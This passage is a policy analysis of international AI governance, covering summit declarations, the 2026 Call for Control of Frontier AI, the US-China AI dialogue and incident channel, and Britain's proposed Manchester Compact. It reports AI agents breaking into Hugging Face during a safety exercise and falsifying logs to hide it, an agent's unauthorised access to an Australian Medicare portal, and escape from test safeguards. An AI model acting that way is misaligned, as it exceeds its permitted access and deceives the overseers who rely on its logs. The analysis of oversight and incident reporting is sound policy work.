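France and India chaired the third summit, in February 2025, and gave it a different purpose. The title of its official text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), reflects the change. The statement's priorities included "ensuring AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and "making AI sustainable for people and the planet". According to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, it also covered the gap between rich and developing countries, market concentration and jobs. It listed safety as one of many subjects for a "global reflection", alongside gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

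Press reports differ on the number of signatories. The Independent's *Refusal to sign AI declaration* reported 57 countries, Computer Weekly reported 61, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counted 64 signatories, including the EU, the African Union Commission and the Vatican. All three count China as a signatory, but not Britain or the United States.

Downing Street said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security, according to The Independent's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. By this account, Britain refused because the statement was too weak. A spokesman denied that the United States had influenced the decision, and a minister, Alex Norris, repeated the denial on television the next day. The denials are weak evidence,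 since the government would have made them whether or not they were true. The security argument has better support, since ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that month. The fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal risked Britain's credibility on AI.

Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its refusal to sign. The Independent mentioned reports that American officials disliked words such as "open", "inclusive" and "sustainable". Vice-President JD Vance made a broader objection in his speech at the summit, saying that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". He also warned other countries against AI deals with "authoritarian regimes", apparently meaning China. Signing a text alongside the Chinese government after that warning would have been awkward, although the Biden administration had signed one with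 China at Bletchley.

China had little reason to refuse. The statement linked AI to the UN's development goals, and the version that Canada's Prime Minister published favoured solutions based on open AI models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers. Chinese diplomats make similar arguments at the UN, where China's permanent representative, Fu Cong, said in 2026 that AI should not become "the preserve of rich countries or wealthy elites", according to China Daily's *China Calls for Stronger Intl Cooperation on AI* (2026).

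### Consensus at the United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted one AI resolution led by the United States and another led by China, both by consensus, meaning that no member insisted on a vote. Joining a consensus requires less of a government than signing a declaration, since it only has to avoid objecting. Still, either country could have forced a vote on the other's resolution, and neither did.

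The American resolution promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The leaders in Seoul welcomed it a few weeks later and said it had strengthened global understanding that AI systems need safeguards. The Chinese resolution dealt with capacity building, which means helping countries get the skills, computing power and data to use AI. China has since formed a group of friendly states on the subject, which it chairs with Zambia. The group has held four open meetings at the UN and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives of member states taking part. The Chinese resolution was not binding, but it led to these meetings and workshops, which deal more with access to AI than with its dangers.

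The American resolution also helps to explain what happened in Paris. American diplomats put "sustainable development" in its title in 2024. Less than a year later, after Trump had replaced Biden, American officials reportedly objected to the word "sustainable".

### The Call for Control and Britain's absence

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal at the UN. The full text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on a page. Its signatories cite recent cases of AI systems getting round test safeguards and gaining access to real systems without permission. They state that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control", and then make three requests:

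- Companies should adopt open safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

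Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The Call does not create such a body. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the Call also doesn't name any thresholds or set up compulsory testing. The leaders address their request for "mandatory" testing to companies, which is odd because only governments can make a test mandatory for every company, and the part addressed to governments does not ask them to.

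The first list had 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later the total was 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the Call the day it launched, and the UN's scientific panel released a brief on loss of human control the same day (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026).

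Few people expected Trump to sign. The next day he told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. China's absence is more puzzling, because the Call's central sentence and its proposed institution both resemble what Xi has called for since 2023. But the Call also asks for independent evaluators with access to companies' models and for an institution that could enable verification. The Chinese government may favour human control in general but not want outsiders inspecting its laboratories.

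Britain's absence drew the most comment, because it had hosted the first summit and many of its usual partners signed. Chatham House called Britain "noticeably absent" from a group of middle powers, countries with some influence over AI but far less than the United States or China. According to Nation.Cymru, the former cabinet minister Darren Jones wanted Britain to sign and then negotiate the details with Washington. He thought governments could compromise by agreeing on mandatory testing of frontier models without undermining competition between companies or countries.

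Burnham responded in his own UN speech, hours after Trump's. According to Hughes, in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, he said that his G20 plan would "bring together welcome initiatives from others", including Norway's. That does not explain why he could not also endorse Norway's initiative. One plausible explanation is that he was about to meet Trump for the first time and wanted to appear as a broker, which would have been harder a day after endorsing a new international institution. A simpler one is that the government would have been asking other countries for mandatory tests that it had not legislated for at home.

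Britain did not sign the Call but still works with countries that did. In October it renewed an AI security partnership with Canada, whose prime minister had signed. Their joint statement, published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026), mentions Canada's signature and covers compatible standards, information sharing, regular exchanges about frontier capabilities and possibly coordinated tests. In practical terms, the two countries agreed on more in that statement than the Call would have required of them.

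### Has agreement shrunk since Bletchley?

The fall from three signatures to none is weak evidence that the three countries have moved steadily apart. China was already absent from the practical work at Bletchley, so the later summits partly revealed a division that the declaration had obscured. None of the three objected to the two General Assembly resolutions, one passed before the Seoul summit and one after it. The Call was an appeal by a group of leaders who invited others to join, so staying off its first list was a much smaller step than refusing to sign a summit declaration. The series also contains only four texts, and adding New Delhi or the UN votes could change the pattern.

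Changes of government also account for some of the fall. Biden and Rishi Sunak, whose governments joined the Bletchley Declaration, have left office. Trump took over from Biden three weeks before the Paris summit. The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, so he did not have to withdraw from it. China has had the same leader throughout, and its position has changed least.

The United States has clearly become less willing to endorse international texts of this kind. The evidence on Britain is mixed, since it refused one text as too vague and stayed out of another that was more demanding. China signed in Paris after signing nothing in Seoul. An overall count does not show that these governments moved in different directions.

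### Do vaguer texts attract more signatures?

The table may also show that countries sign texts that ask little of them. The numbers partly support this. Ten countries and the EU took part in the testing statement, 28 countries joined the general declaration the day before, and about 60 signed in Paris, where safety was a minor subject. Every UN member let the General Assembly resolutions through, and these asked for very little that a government could fail to do.

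The Seoul ministers' statement is more specific than the Bletchley Declaration and has almost as many signatories. Brazil, China and Ireland signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, while Mexico and New Zealand joined in Seoul. The Call for Control asks for more than either, yet 20 countries signed it at once, half of which had not been at Bletchley. The number of signatures also depends on who was invited. Bletchley was a small summit, while people from over 100 countries came to Paris, so the Paris statement could collect twice as many signatures even if a smaller share of the countries present signed it.

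The pattern is more consistent for the three countries alone. All three accepted the texts that did not require them to change what they were doing. At least one refused each text that went further, and which one depended on the subject. China stayed out of texts on joint testing and cooperation between safety institutes. The United States rejected a text about inclusion and sustainability, and Trump later rejected global control of AI altogether. Britain complained that the Paris statement did too little on security.

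Removing the language on inclusion and sustainability from a joint declaration might help win US support but would make the text less attractive to China and many developing countries. Adding stronger security commitments might please the UK but alarm China. A text that left out both would probably closely resemble the Bletchley Declaration, which all three countries have already accepted.

### What companies have signed

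Companies decide whether to train and release a model, so their signatures may matter more than those of governments. At the Seoul summit, 16 AI companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's announcement, they promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. In February 2025, Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined, according to MLex (2025).

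Chinese companies thus accepted a more concrete promise at Seoul than their government did. The government may have been content to let them, or may have seen no need to intervene in a voluntary pledge. American and Chinese developers have agreed to the same text on when to hold back a model, but their governments have not agreed on this in any text in the table.

The pledge to publish a framework is also unusually easy to check, because outsiders can see whether a company has published one. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because the company itself judges whether it has reduced the risks enough, and outsiders may never learn about a model it decided not to build.

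France was also missing from the Call's first list. In November 2026 its president, Emmanuel Macron, obtained further promises, this time from AI companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed his Paris Call for AI Safety and promised to have mechanisms for shutting down their systems. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked means of enforcement. An outside engineer could, however, test a shutdown mechanism if the companies allowed it.

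## What the United States and China have agreed in direct talks

After direct talks since 2024, China and the United States have both published the same commitments on three subjects: human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Only the American side says they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions generally.

### Geneva, May 2024

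Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese account, which the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa relayed in *Радио Китай* (2024), described a constructive exchange on technological risks and global governance, and recorded China's objection to American restrictions on its AI sector. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, so its subject is uncertain.

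Technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the talks, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a mismatch between technical experts and political officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

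Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) described the results of the talks as modest. There was no second round. The channel did not continue after Trump succeeded Biden, which Asia Society attributes mainly to how the American side had staffed it.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached a more specific agreement in Lima in November 2024, two months before Biden left office. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary included the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The White House also said both leaders wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

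Robert Daly, who directed a China institute at the Wilson Center in Washington, argued that the principle was less obvious than it sounded. In CNA's *Trump looms large over meeting between Biden and Xi*, he called it the first nuclear agreement of its kind between the two countries. The United States had pressed a reluctant China for months to discuss nuclear arms, and official talks had stalled.

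The commitment probably required little change from either government, since neither had shown any wish to let a computer launch its missiles. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still analyse radar data, warn a president of incoming missiles and recommend a response, leaving him a few minutes to agree. Neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures, so neither can confirm that the other is complying. Even so, Asia Society, writing ahead of the new dialogue, considered the Lima commitment the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached.

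### A new dialogue, led by trade negotiators

China was the first to announce the next agreement. On 19 May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, Xinhua reported. He was answering a question at a daily briefing, and he did not give a date or agenda for the dialogue or name a delegation.

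Talks began four months later. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met in New York on 20 September and in Washington on 23 September, just before Xi's state visit. World Journal's *美中經貿磋商達多項共識 就AI首次對話* reported China's commerce ministry as saying that the two men, as lead negotiators, had held the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultation mechanism. That count excludes the earlier talks in Geneva. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that follow-up would go through the same mechanism. The ministry did not say what the two men had discussed about AI, but Berkowitz reported that Bessent had focused on creating the incident channel.

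Moving the subject to trade negotiators makes the talks less likely to lapse for lack of someone to hold them, because Bessent and He meet often and can speak for their presidents. But neither is an AI specialist, and they also negotiate tariffs. A dispute over soybeans or chips could now delay talks about runaway AI agents, and either side could ask for a trade concession in return for cooperating on safety.

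Trump did not go into the summit seeking new rules. Before the talks, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", that China's position was the same, and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have responsibility to ensure AI development*. The Chinese account of the talks, published by Xinhua, paraphrases Trump as saying that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. He may have meant both statements, but the second is not a direct quotation.

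### The September texts side by side

The White House published its version late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | American text | Chinese text, in official English |
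|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

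The two texts are so similar that they almost certainly came from a shared draft. That makes the September agreement the firmest on AI between the two governments since Lima. It is also the only one that promises a procedure for emergencies. The texts differ slightly on dates, as a meeting in October would have satisfied a literal reading of the American text but not of the Chinese one. The Chinese-language list of eight agreed points, also from Xinhua, gives November too.

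The two governments disagree, politely, about what to call the technology. The White House claimed that both sides had adopted "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence". China has not confirmed Trump's claim that Xi liked the new term.

Neither text specifies which risks the dialogue should cover. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that Bessent mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. Xi spoke at the White House about misuse, malicious use and keeping the technology under human control. These lists overlap enough for a first meeting. The governments differ more about where the talks should lead. Guo presented them as a path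 towards UN-centred global governance, an idea Trump had rejected in his UN speech days earlier.

### Shenzhen: an American account and a Chinese silence

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practice on testing advanced models before release. The purpose was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against having illusions about the differences between the countries.

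Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the main achievements of the trip. His wording shifts in the remarks that AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

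These would be quite different rules. If "any military decision" needs a person, an air defence system could not choose its own targets, even against a swarm of drones arriving faster than a crew could react. If the rule covers only the start of a major operation, a commander could approve an attack and leave the rest to machines. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that the governments have yet to decide what counts as major and how much human participation is enough.

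In the official Chinese account, by 杨 and 王, Xi's only sentence on AI is about *anquan* risks and human control, and it does not mention military use. In the same account, Trump proposes more cooperation on farm goods, energy and super intelligence.

*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account also left out the trade truce, chip controls, rare earths and the Americans in Chinese detention, so its silence on this point does not amount to a denial. The claim also fits what Xi accepted in Lima. But Bessent was defending a trip that had produced little else, and the White House does not appear to have published a text of the military agreement. Trump and Xi put their names to a joint declaration on peace with Vladimir Putin that week, so they could have put this in writing too.

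If the agreement is real, it requires more of China than the Lima agreement did. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. Keeping a human in the loop slows those decisions, and it would slow American commanders too.

Trump has described something vaguer. After his remarks to NBC about minimal guardrails, he told reporters in Washington on 20 November that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The announcement is still a change from September, when he wanted to leave everything as it was.

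### The November exchange and Miami

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as due, and neither government seems to have announced it since. Bessent had just been to Shenzhen and He Lifeng attended the leaders' meeting, so the two could easily have talked there. The presidents' conversation about AI might also count as the exchange, if both governments said so.

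The only conversation on record in the AI dialogue so far took place in September. By comparison, the Board of Trade, a new body for negotiating tariff cuts, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it within a week (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Governments sometimes keep security talks quieter than trade talks, so the lack of a similar announcement about AI doesn't prove that nothing more has happened.

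In September, China named He and Bessent as the leads of the dialogue, but neither government has confirmed that they would lead the November round or said which agencies would send people.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reported that they would probably decide on the tariff cuts and the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January, at that meeting. Neither side appears to have announced any AI business for it, and the joint guardrails, unlike the truce, have no deadline.

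### What an incident channel needs

Installing a phone line is easier than deciding when someone must answer it, and the September texts leave that decision open.

The governments first need to define an AI incident, and the three experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describe it differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, includes unexpected behaviour during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI.

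They also need a threshold for using the channel, because AI agents constantly misbehave in small ways and reporting every case would soon make the important ones hard to notice. The threshold could be an amount of damage, a type of target or a type of behaviour. Damage is the easiest to defend afterwards but the slowest to measure, since victims may need weeks to find out what they have lost. A type of target, such as hospitals or power grids, allows a quicker decision.

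Triolo expects the channel to need its own technical staff, perhaps in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulators. Sisson adds that an incident touching nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly, so the staff would need authority to contact them at any hour. EconoTimes noted that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

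Triolo points out that for a deadline to work, both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Without a federal rule of this kind, Washington might not have the information in time to keep a promise to warn Beijing within 24 hours. China's cybersecurity rules set deadlines of a few hours, but they apply to network operators and might not cover a laboratory whose agent had attacked someone else's network.

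The last requirement is protection for what each side discloses. A useful warning may explain how an agent escaped, which weakness it exploited and how capable it is, all of which would be useful to a rival's intelligence service. A government might also fear that its warning would be used as evidence in a sanctions case or in a propaganda campaign. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts depends on how the two sides handle this. They could, for example, limit the first alert to which systems are at risk and how to stop the attack, and agree not to publish it. A company would need similar assurances before it told its own government everything.

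### Would anyone have had to report the Hugging Face attack?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test case. According to VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into the platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's technical report and press coverage in August, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

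If the incident channel had existed then, along with the rules now in force, the first report could only have come from OpenAI, and no federal law would have required one. California's law might have required one if the falsified logs counted as deceiving the developer and the exception for tests did not apply. OpenAI would then have had 15 days from its discovery, until 4 August, to report to a state emergency office in Sacramento that has no part in talks with China.

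Even if the federal government had heard in time, whether it had to warn China would depend on the definition. Under Triolo's trigger it would have had to, because agents had gained access to an internet service in one of the two countries. Under Chan's it probably would not, since nobody reported the kind of harm that comes from closing a hospital. The case fits Sisson's first category, unexpected behaviour during research, well, but that category doesn't set a threshold for when a warning is required.

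China would have had a practical reason to want the warning. Chinese developers publish many of their open-weight models on Hugging Face, so an intruder there could in principle have tampered with files that companies in both countries use. American officials might have answered that the matter was domestic because the victim was an American company. The September texts do not resolve this question.

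Timing is also a problem. If a 24-hour deadline ran from the attack, it would have expired before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. If it ran from OpenAI's discovery, the alert would have come on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. The alert would still have contained one valuable fact that nobody in Washington could have supplied before 20 July, which is that the attacker was an escaped test and not a foreign government.

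No one would have had a clear duty to report the attack to China at any point. A stricter channel would have helped only after OpenAI worked out what had happened, so a faster warning would have required better monitoring inside the company. No agreement between governments currently covers such monitoring.

### The Medicare portal and the problem of delay

In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to ChinaTechNews. Australia learned of it only months later.

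Australia is one of America's closest allies, and the two share intelligence every day. If news of a break-in at a government health portal took months to pass between them, goodwill between governments is not enough to speed it up. A company may fail to notice what its agent has done, take time to investigate after noticing, or know and put off telling the victim. A deadline that starts when the company discovers the incident addresses only the last two causes of delay. To address the first, the company would have to keep records of what its agents do outside their test environments and check them promptly.

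Read strictly, the new channel would also not cover this case, since it connects two governments and has no provision for harm to a third. If a Chinese agent broke into a British hospital, the September agreement would not oblige Beijing to tell London, or Washington to do so if it heard first.

Delay matters more between rivals than between allies. Australian officials had little reason to suspect an American attack. But an official in Beijing who found an American AI agent inside a government system, or one in Washington who found a Chinese agent, would have to consider that someone had sent it, and might begin preparing a response long before an explanation arrived.

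### The case against the channel, and the reply

Sceptics argue that China gains the standing of an equal AI power, while the United States gets only another meeting. The agreement contains no penalty for staying silent, does not define an incident and sets no deadline. Kuo Yu-jen, a professor at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University, told reporters that Xi's goal in this year's summits was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said the United States had gained nothing strategically.

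The arrangement also depends heavily on two men. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", Ng reported. The Geneva talks show what can happen when a leader leaves office. Within two months, Trump has also moved from leaving AI alone to supporting joint guardrails, and he could move back. A channel with permanent staff, a published procedure and a few routine test calls would be harder to abandon quietly than an understanding between presidents.

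Defenders of the talks mostly accept these points and expect less from them. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the September results might already be close to the most the two governments could achieve, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thought that talking could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle for each side explaining how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home, and neither his proposal nor McGuire's requires one government to believe the other's promises.

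Li Yan, who heads a technology institute at a state think tank in Beijing, describes the AI race in *習近平訪美* (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither side will pause alone because each fears losing its position. Li expects the rivalry to continue but still wants the two countries to report safety incidents and mark out dangerous behaviour, so that they misjudge each other less often. Bessent makes a similar argument about preventing misunderstanding, though the two would disagree about chip controls, which Li treats as a misuse of national security.

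The reply is strong for accidents, because the government an escaped agent came from usually wants it stopped too, and both sides lose if the victim mistakes it for a deliberate attack. It is weaker for deliberate attacks, because a government that had ordered one would also call to say it was an accident. The caller would need to give the other side something it could use and check at once, such as the addresses the agent was working from, the passwords it had stolen or a way to shut it down. An official in Beijing could block an address and see whether the attack stops without having to trust Washington.

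## Britain's talks with China and its attempt to broker an agreement

Britain and China have an official dialogue on AI that is older than the one Trump and Xi agreed in 2026 and has attracted much less attention. The two governments held a round in Beijing on 20 May 2025 and another on 20 May 2026, one day after China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue with the United States.

### Two rounds in Beijing

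Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, and Chris Jones, a technology director at the British Foreign Office, chaired the 2025 round. According to *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China also sent officials from its economic planning, science and industry ministries and from the internet regulator that approves AI services. The British side included officials from the technology and trade departments, the Cabinet Office and the embassy. The two delegations were better matched than those in Geneva in 2024, where American technology officials met the Chinese diplomats responsible for North America.

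The ministry's account contains little about safety and does not mention frontier models, loss of control, testing or incidents. The two sides supported "sound, safe, and orderly development" and agreed to keep in touch about global AI governance, help developing countries build their skills, and carry out the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN text from 2024. These are priorities China promotes at the UN, and a British account might have stressed others.

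The 2026 round had the same chairs and included officials from the same ministries. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), which summarises an official Chinese-language statement, reports that the two governments supported stronger practical cooperation and agreed to keep communicating about governance. The repeated meeting is a shared procedure, but its only known result so far is a promise to continue. The British government has since abolished its technology department, so the next round will probably need a partly new British team.

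AI also came up when Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, met her Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Beijing on 2 June 2026. She listed it with trade, finance, energy and climate change as areas where Britain would expand cooperation, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Its place in that list suggests cooperation on AI as an industry more than on its dangers. Wang said the January visit to China by Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had set relations on a new course. He also asked Britain to define its national security concerns "within reasonable bounds" and to treat Chinese companies fairly.

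### How the Manchester Compact took shape

Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 without a plan for AI. Shortly before he took office, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* reported that his team did not see the technology as a priority in itself. Burnham later told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister a seat in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary under Starmer, told Politico that before Burnham took over, the government had discussed building its G20 presidency around AI.

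Burnham announced the idea at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He said elected governments should make the fundamental decisions about AI, and he took the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis as his model. ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026, in Spanish) reports him saying that small working groups agreed principles during that crisis, which each country then put into effect at home. He wanted the G20 to do the same for AI, with global principles and standards that would give governments "transparency and access".

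Burnham gave the details on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. He named the Manchester Compact and set out four guardrails for it: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checking, and public benefit. He offered AISI's expertise to other countries and created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Prime Minister's Office also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much of this would go to testing.

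G20 leaders would adopt the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Burnham told the committee that responding only then would be too late, so he wants international work to start at once.

### AISI's letter

Burnham based his warning on AISI's letter about AI outpacing human oversight, which the government published the same day. In the passages LBC reported, the institute did not claim to know how far companies' use of AI to build new models would go, or whether AI could ever build better AI without people involved. The institute also warned that signs of self-improvement might be available only after the process had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

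AISI has also measured how quickly AI is improving at cyberattacks, and found that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster, IT Pro reported. If it stayed at five months, those tasks would be about five times as long by the Manchester summit as they were when Burnham spoke. These tests measure hacking skill, so they are only indirect evidence about whether AI can design its own successor.

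The letter responded to a request from Burnham, who had asked the institute to set out its most serious concerns in time for his committee appearance, according to a Politico report that the Greek news site Enikos.gr relayed in December. The letter is therefore not a balanced survey of the evidence. But it states the institute's uncertainty prominently, even though a more alarming one would have suited the occasion better, and this makes it more credible.

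Governments may not see AI self-improvement coming, so they would have to agree on limits before anyone can prove they are needed. The United States and China have both found it easier to discuss dangers that have already appeared.

### The four guardrails, compared with American and Chinese positions

**Human control.** The first guardrail is that AI should do what people want, and that they should be able to notice when it goes wrong and intervene. China has said much the same since 2023, and its safety framework advises developers to keep a way to intervene in an emergency. The Trump administration supports research on controlling AI and, by Bessent's account, human involvement in military decisions. The wording should therefore be easy to agree on, but the guardrail describes a result, and AISI has found no reliable evidence that anyone can guarantee it for much stronger systems. A government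 could sign without knowing whether its companies could comply. Specific requirements for developers, such as keeping records of their agents' actions and regularly testing that they can shut the agents down, would be easier to meet, but governments would find them harder to agree on.

**Openness about risks and incidents.** Developers would tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly. The United States and China have already agreed to warn each other about serious incidents, California requires incident reports, and China sets short deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Public reporting is more difficult, because an immediate report might show criminals how to repeat an attack, and China's incident rules mainly serve regulators. Both governments could more easily accept a quick confidential report to the authorities, followed later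 by a public summary without the technical details. California already plans something similar.

**Independent checking.** Burnham wants independent experts to be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The nearest American commitment is the White House accord, in which six companies accepted an external auditor. China's pre-launch checks on public AI services are independent of the company but not of the state. All three governments might accept a rule requiring someone other than the developer to examine frontier models, if each could choose its own examiners. They are much less likely to accept foreign experts inside their countries' laboratories. The guardrail leaves open which version Britain wants and whether a company could refuse.

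**Public benefit.** The last guardrail is public confidence that AI is a force for good, "built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors". No government will object to building AI for science and medicine, but keeping it from bad actors is hard to reconcile with open-weight models, which Washington and Beijing both encourage and which criminals can download. Burnham's wording also omits China's main theme at the UN, access to AI for poorer countries. Britain could easily add this, because it has already agreed to language on helping developing countries in its dialogue with Beijing. However, the addition could remind American officials of the Paris statement they refused to sign.

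Incident reporting is probably the most promising of the four, because China and the United States have both accepted the principle in writing. They use similar language about human control, but nobody has yet turned it into a test that a developer could fail.

### What the G20 has already agreed

Burnham has an existing agreement to build on. In early September, G20 ministers met at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and all members, including Britain and China, backed a set of American-led principles on AI. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that the principles favour innovation, existing regulators and rules that address demonstrated harms rather than hypothetical ones.

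These principles fit some of his guardrails better than others. In July an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems, so that harm has been demonstrated. A duty to report such incidents fits the September text, and existing cyber or product regulators could enforce it. Recursive self-improvement with no human involvement has not been demonstrated, and AISI is concerned that governments may learn of it too late. On a strict reading, the G20 has already advised against making rules for that kind of risk.

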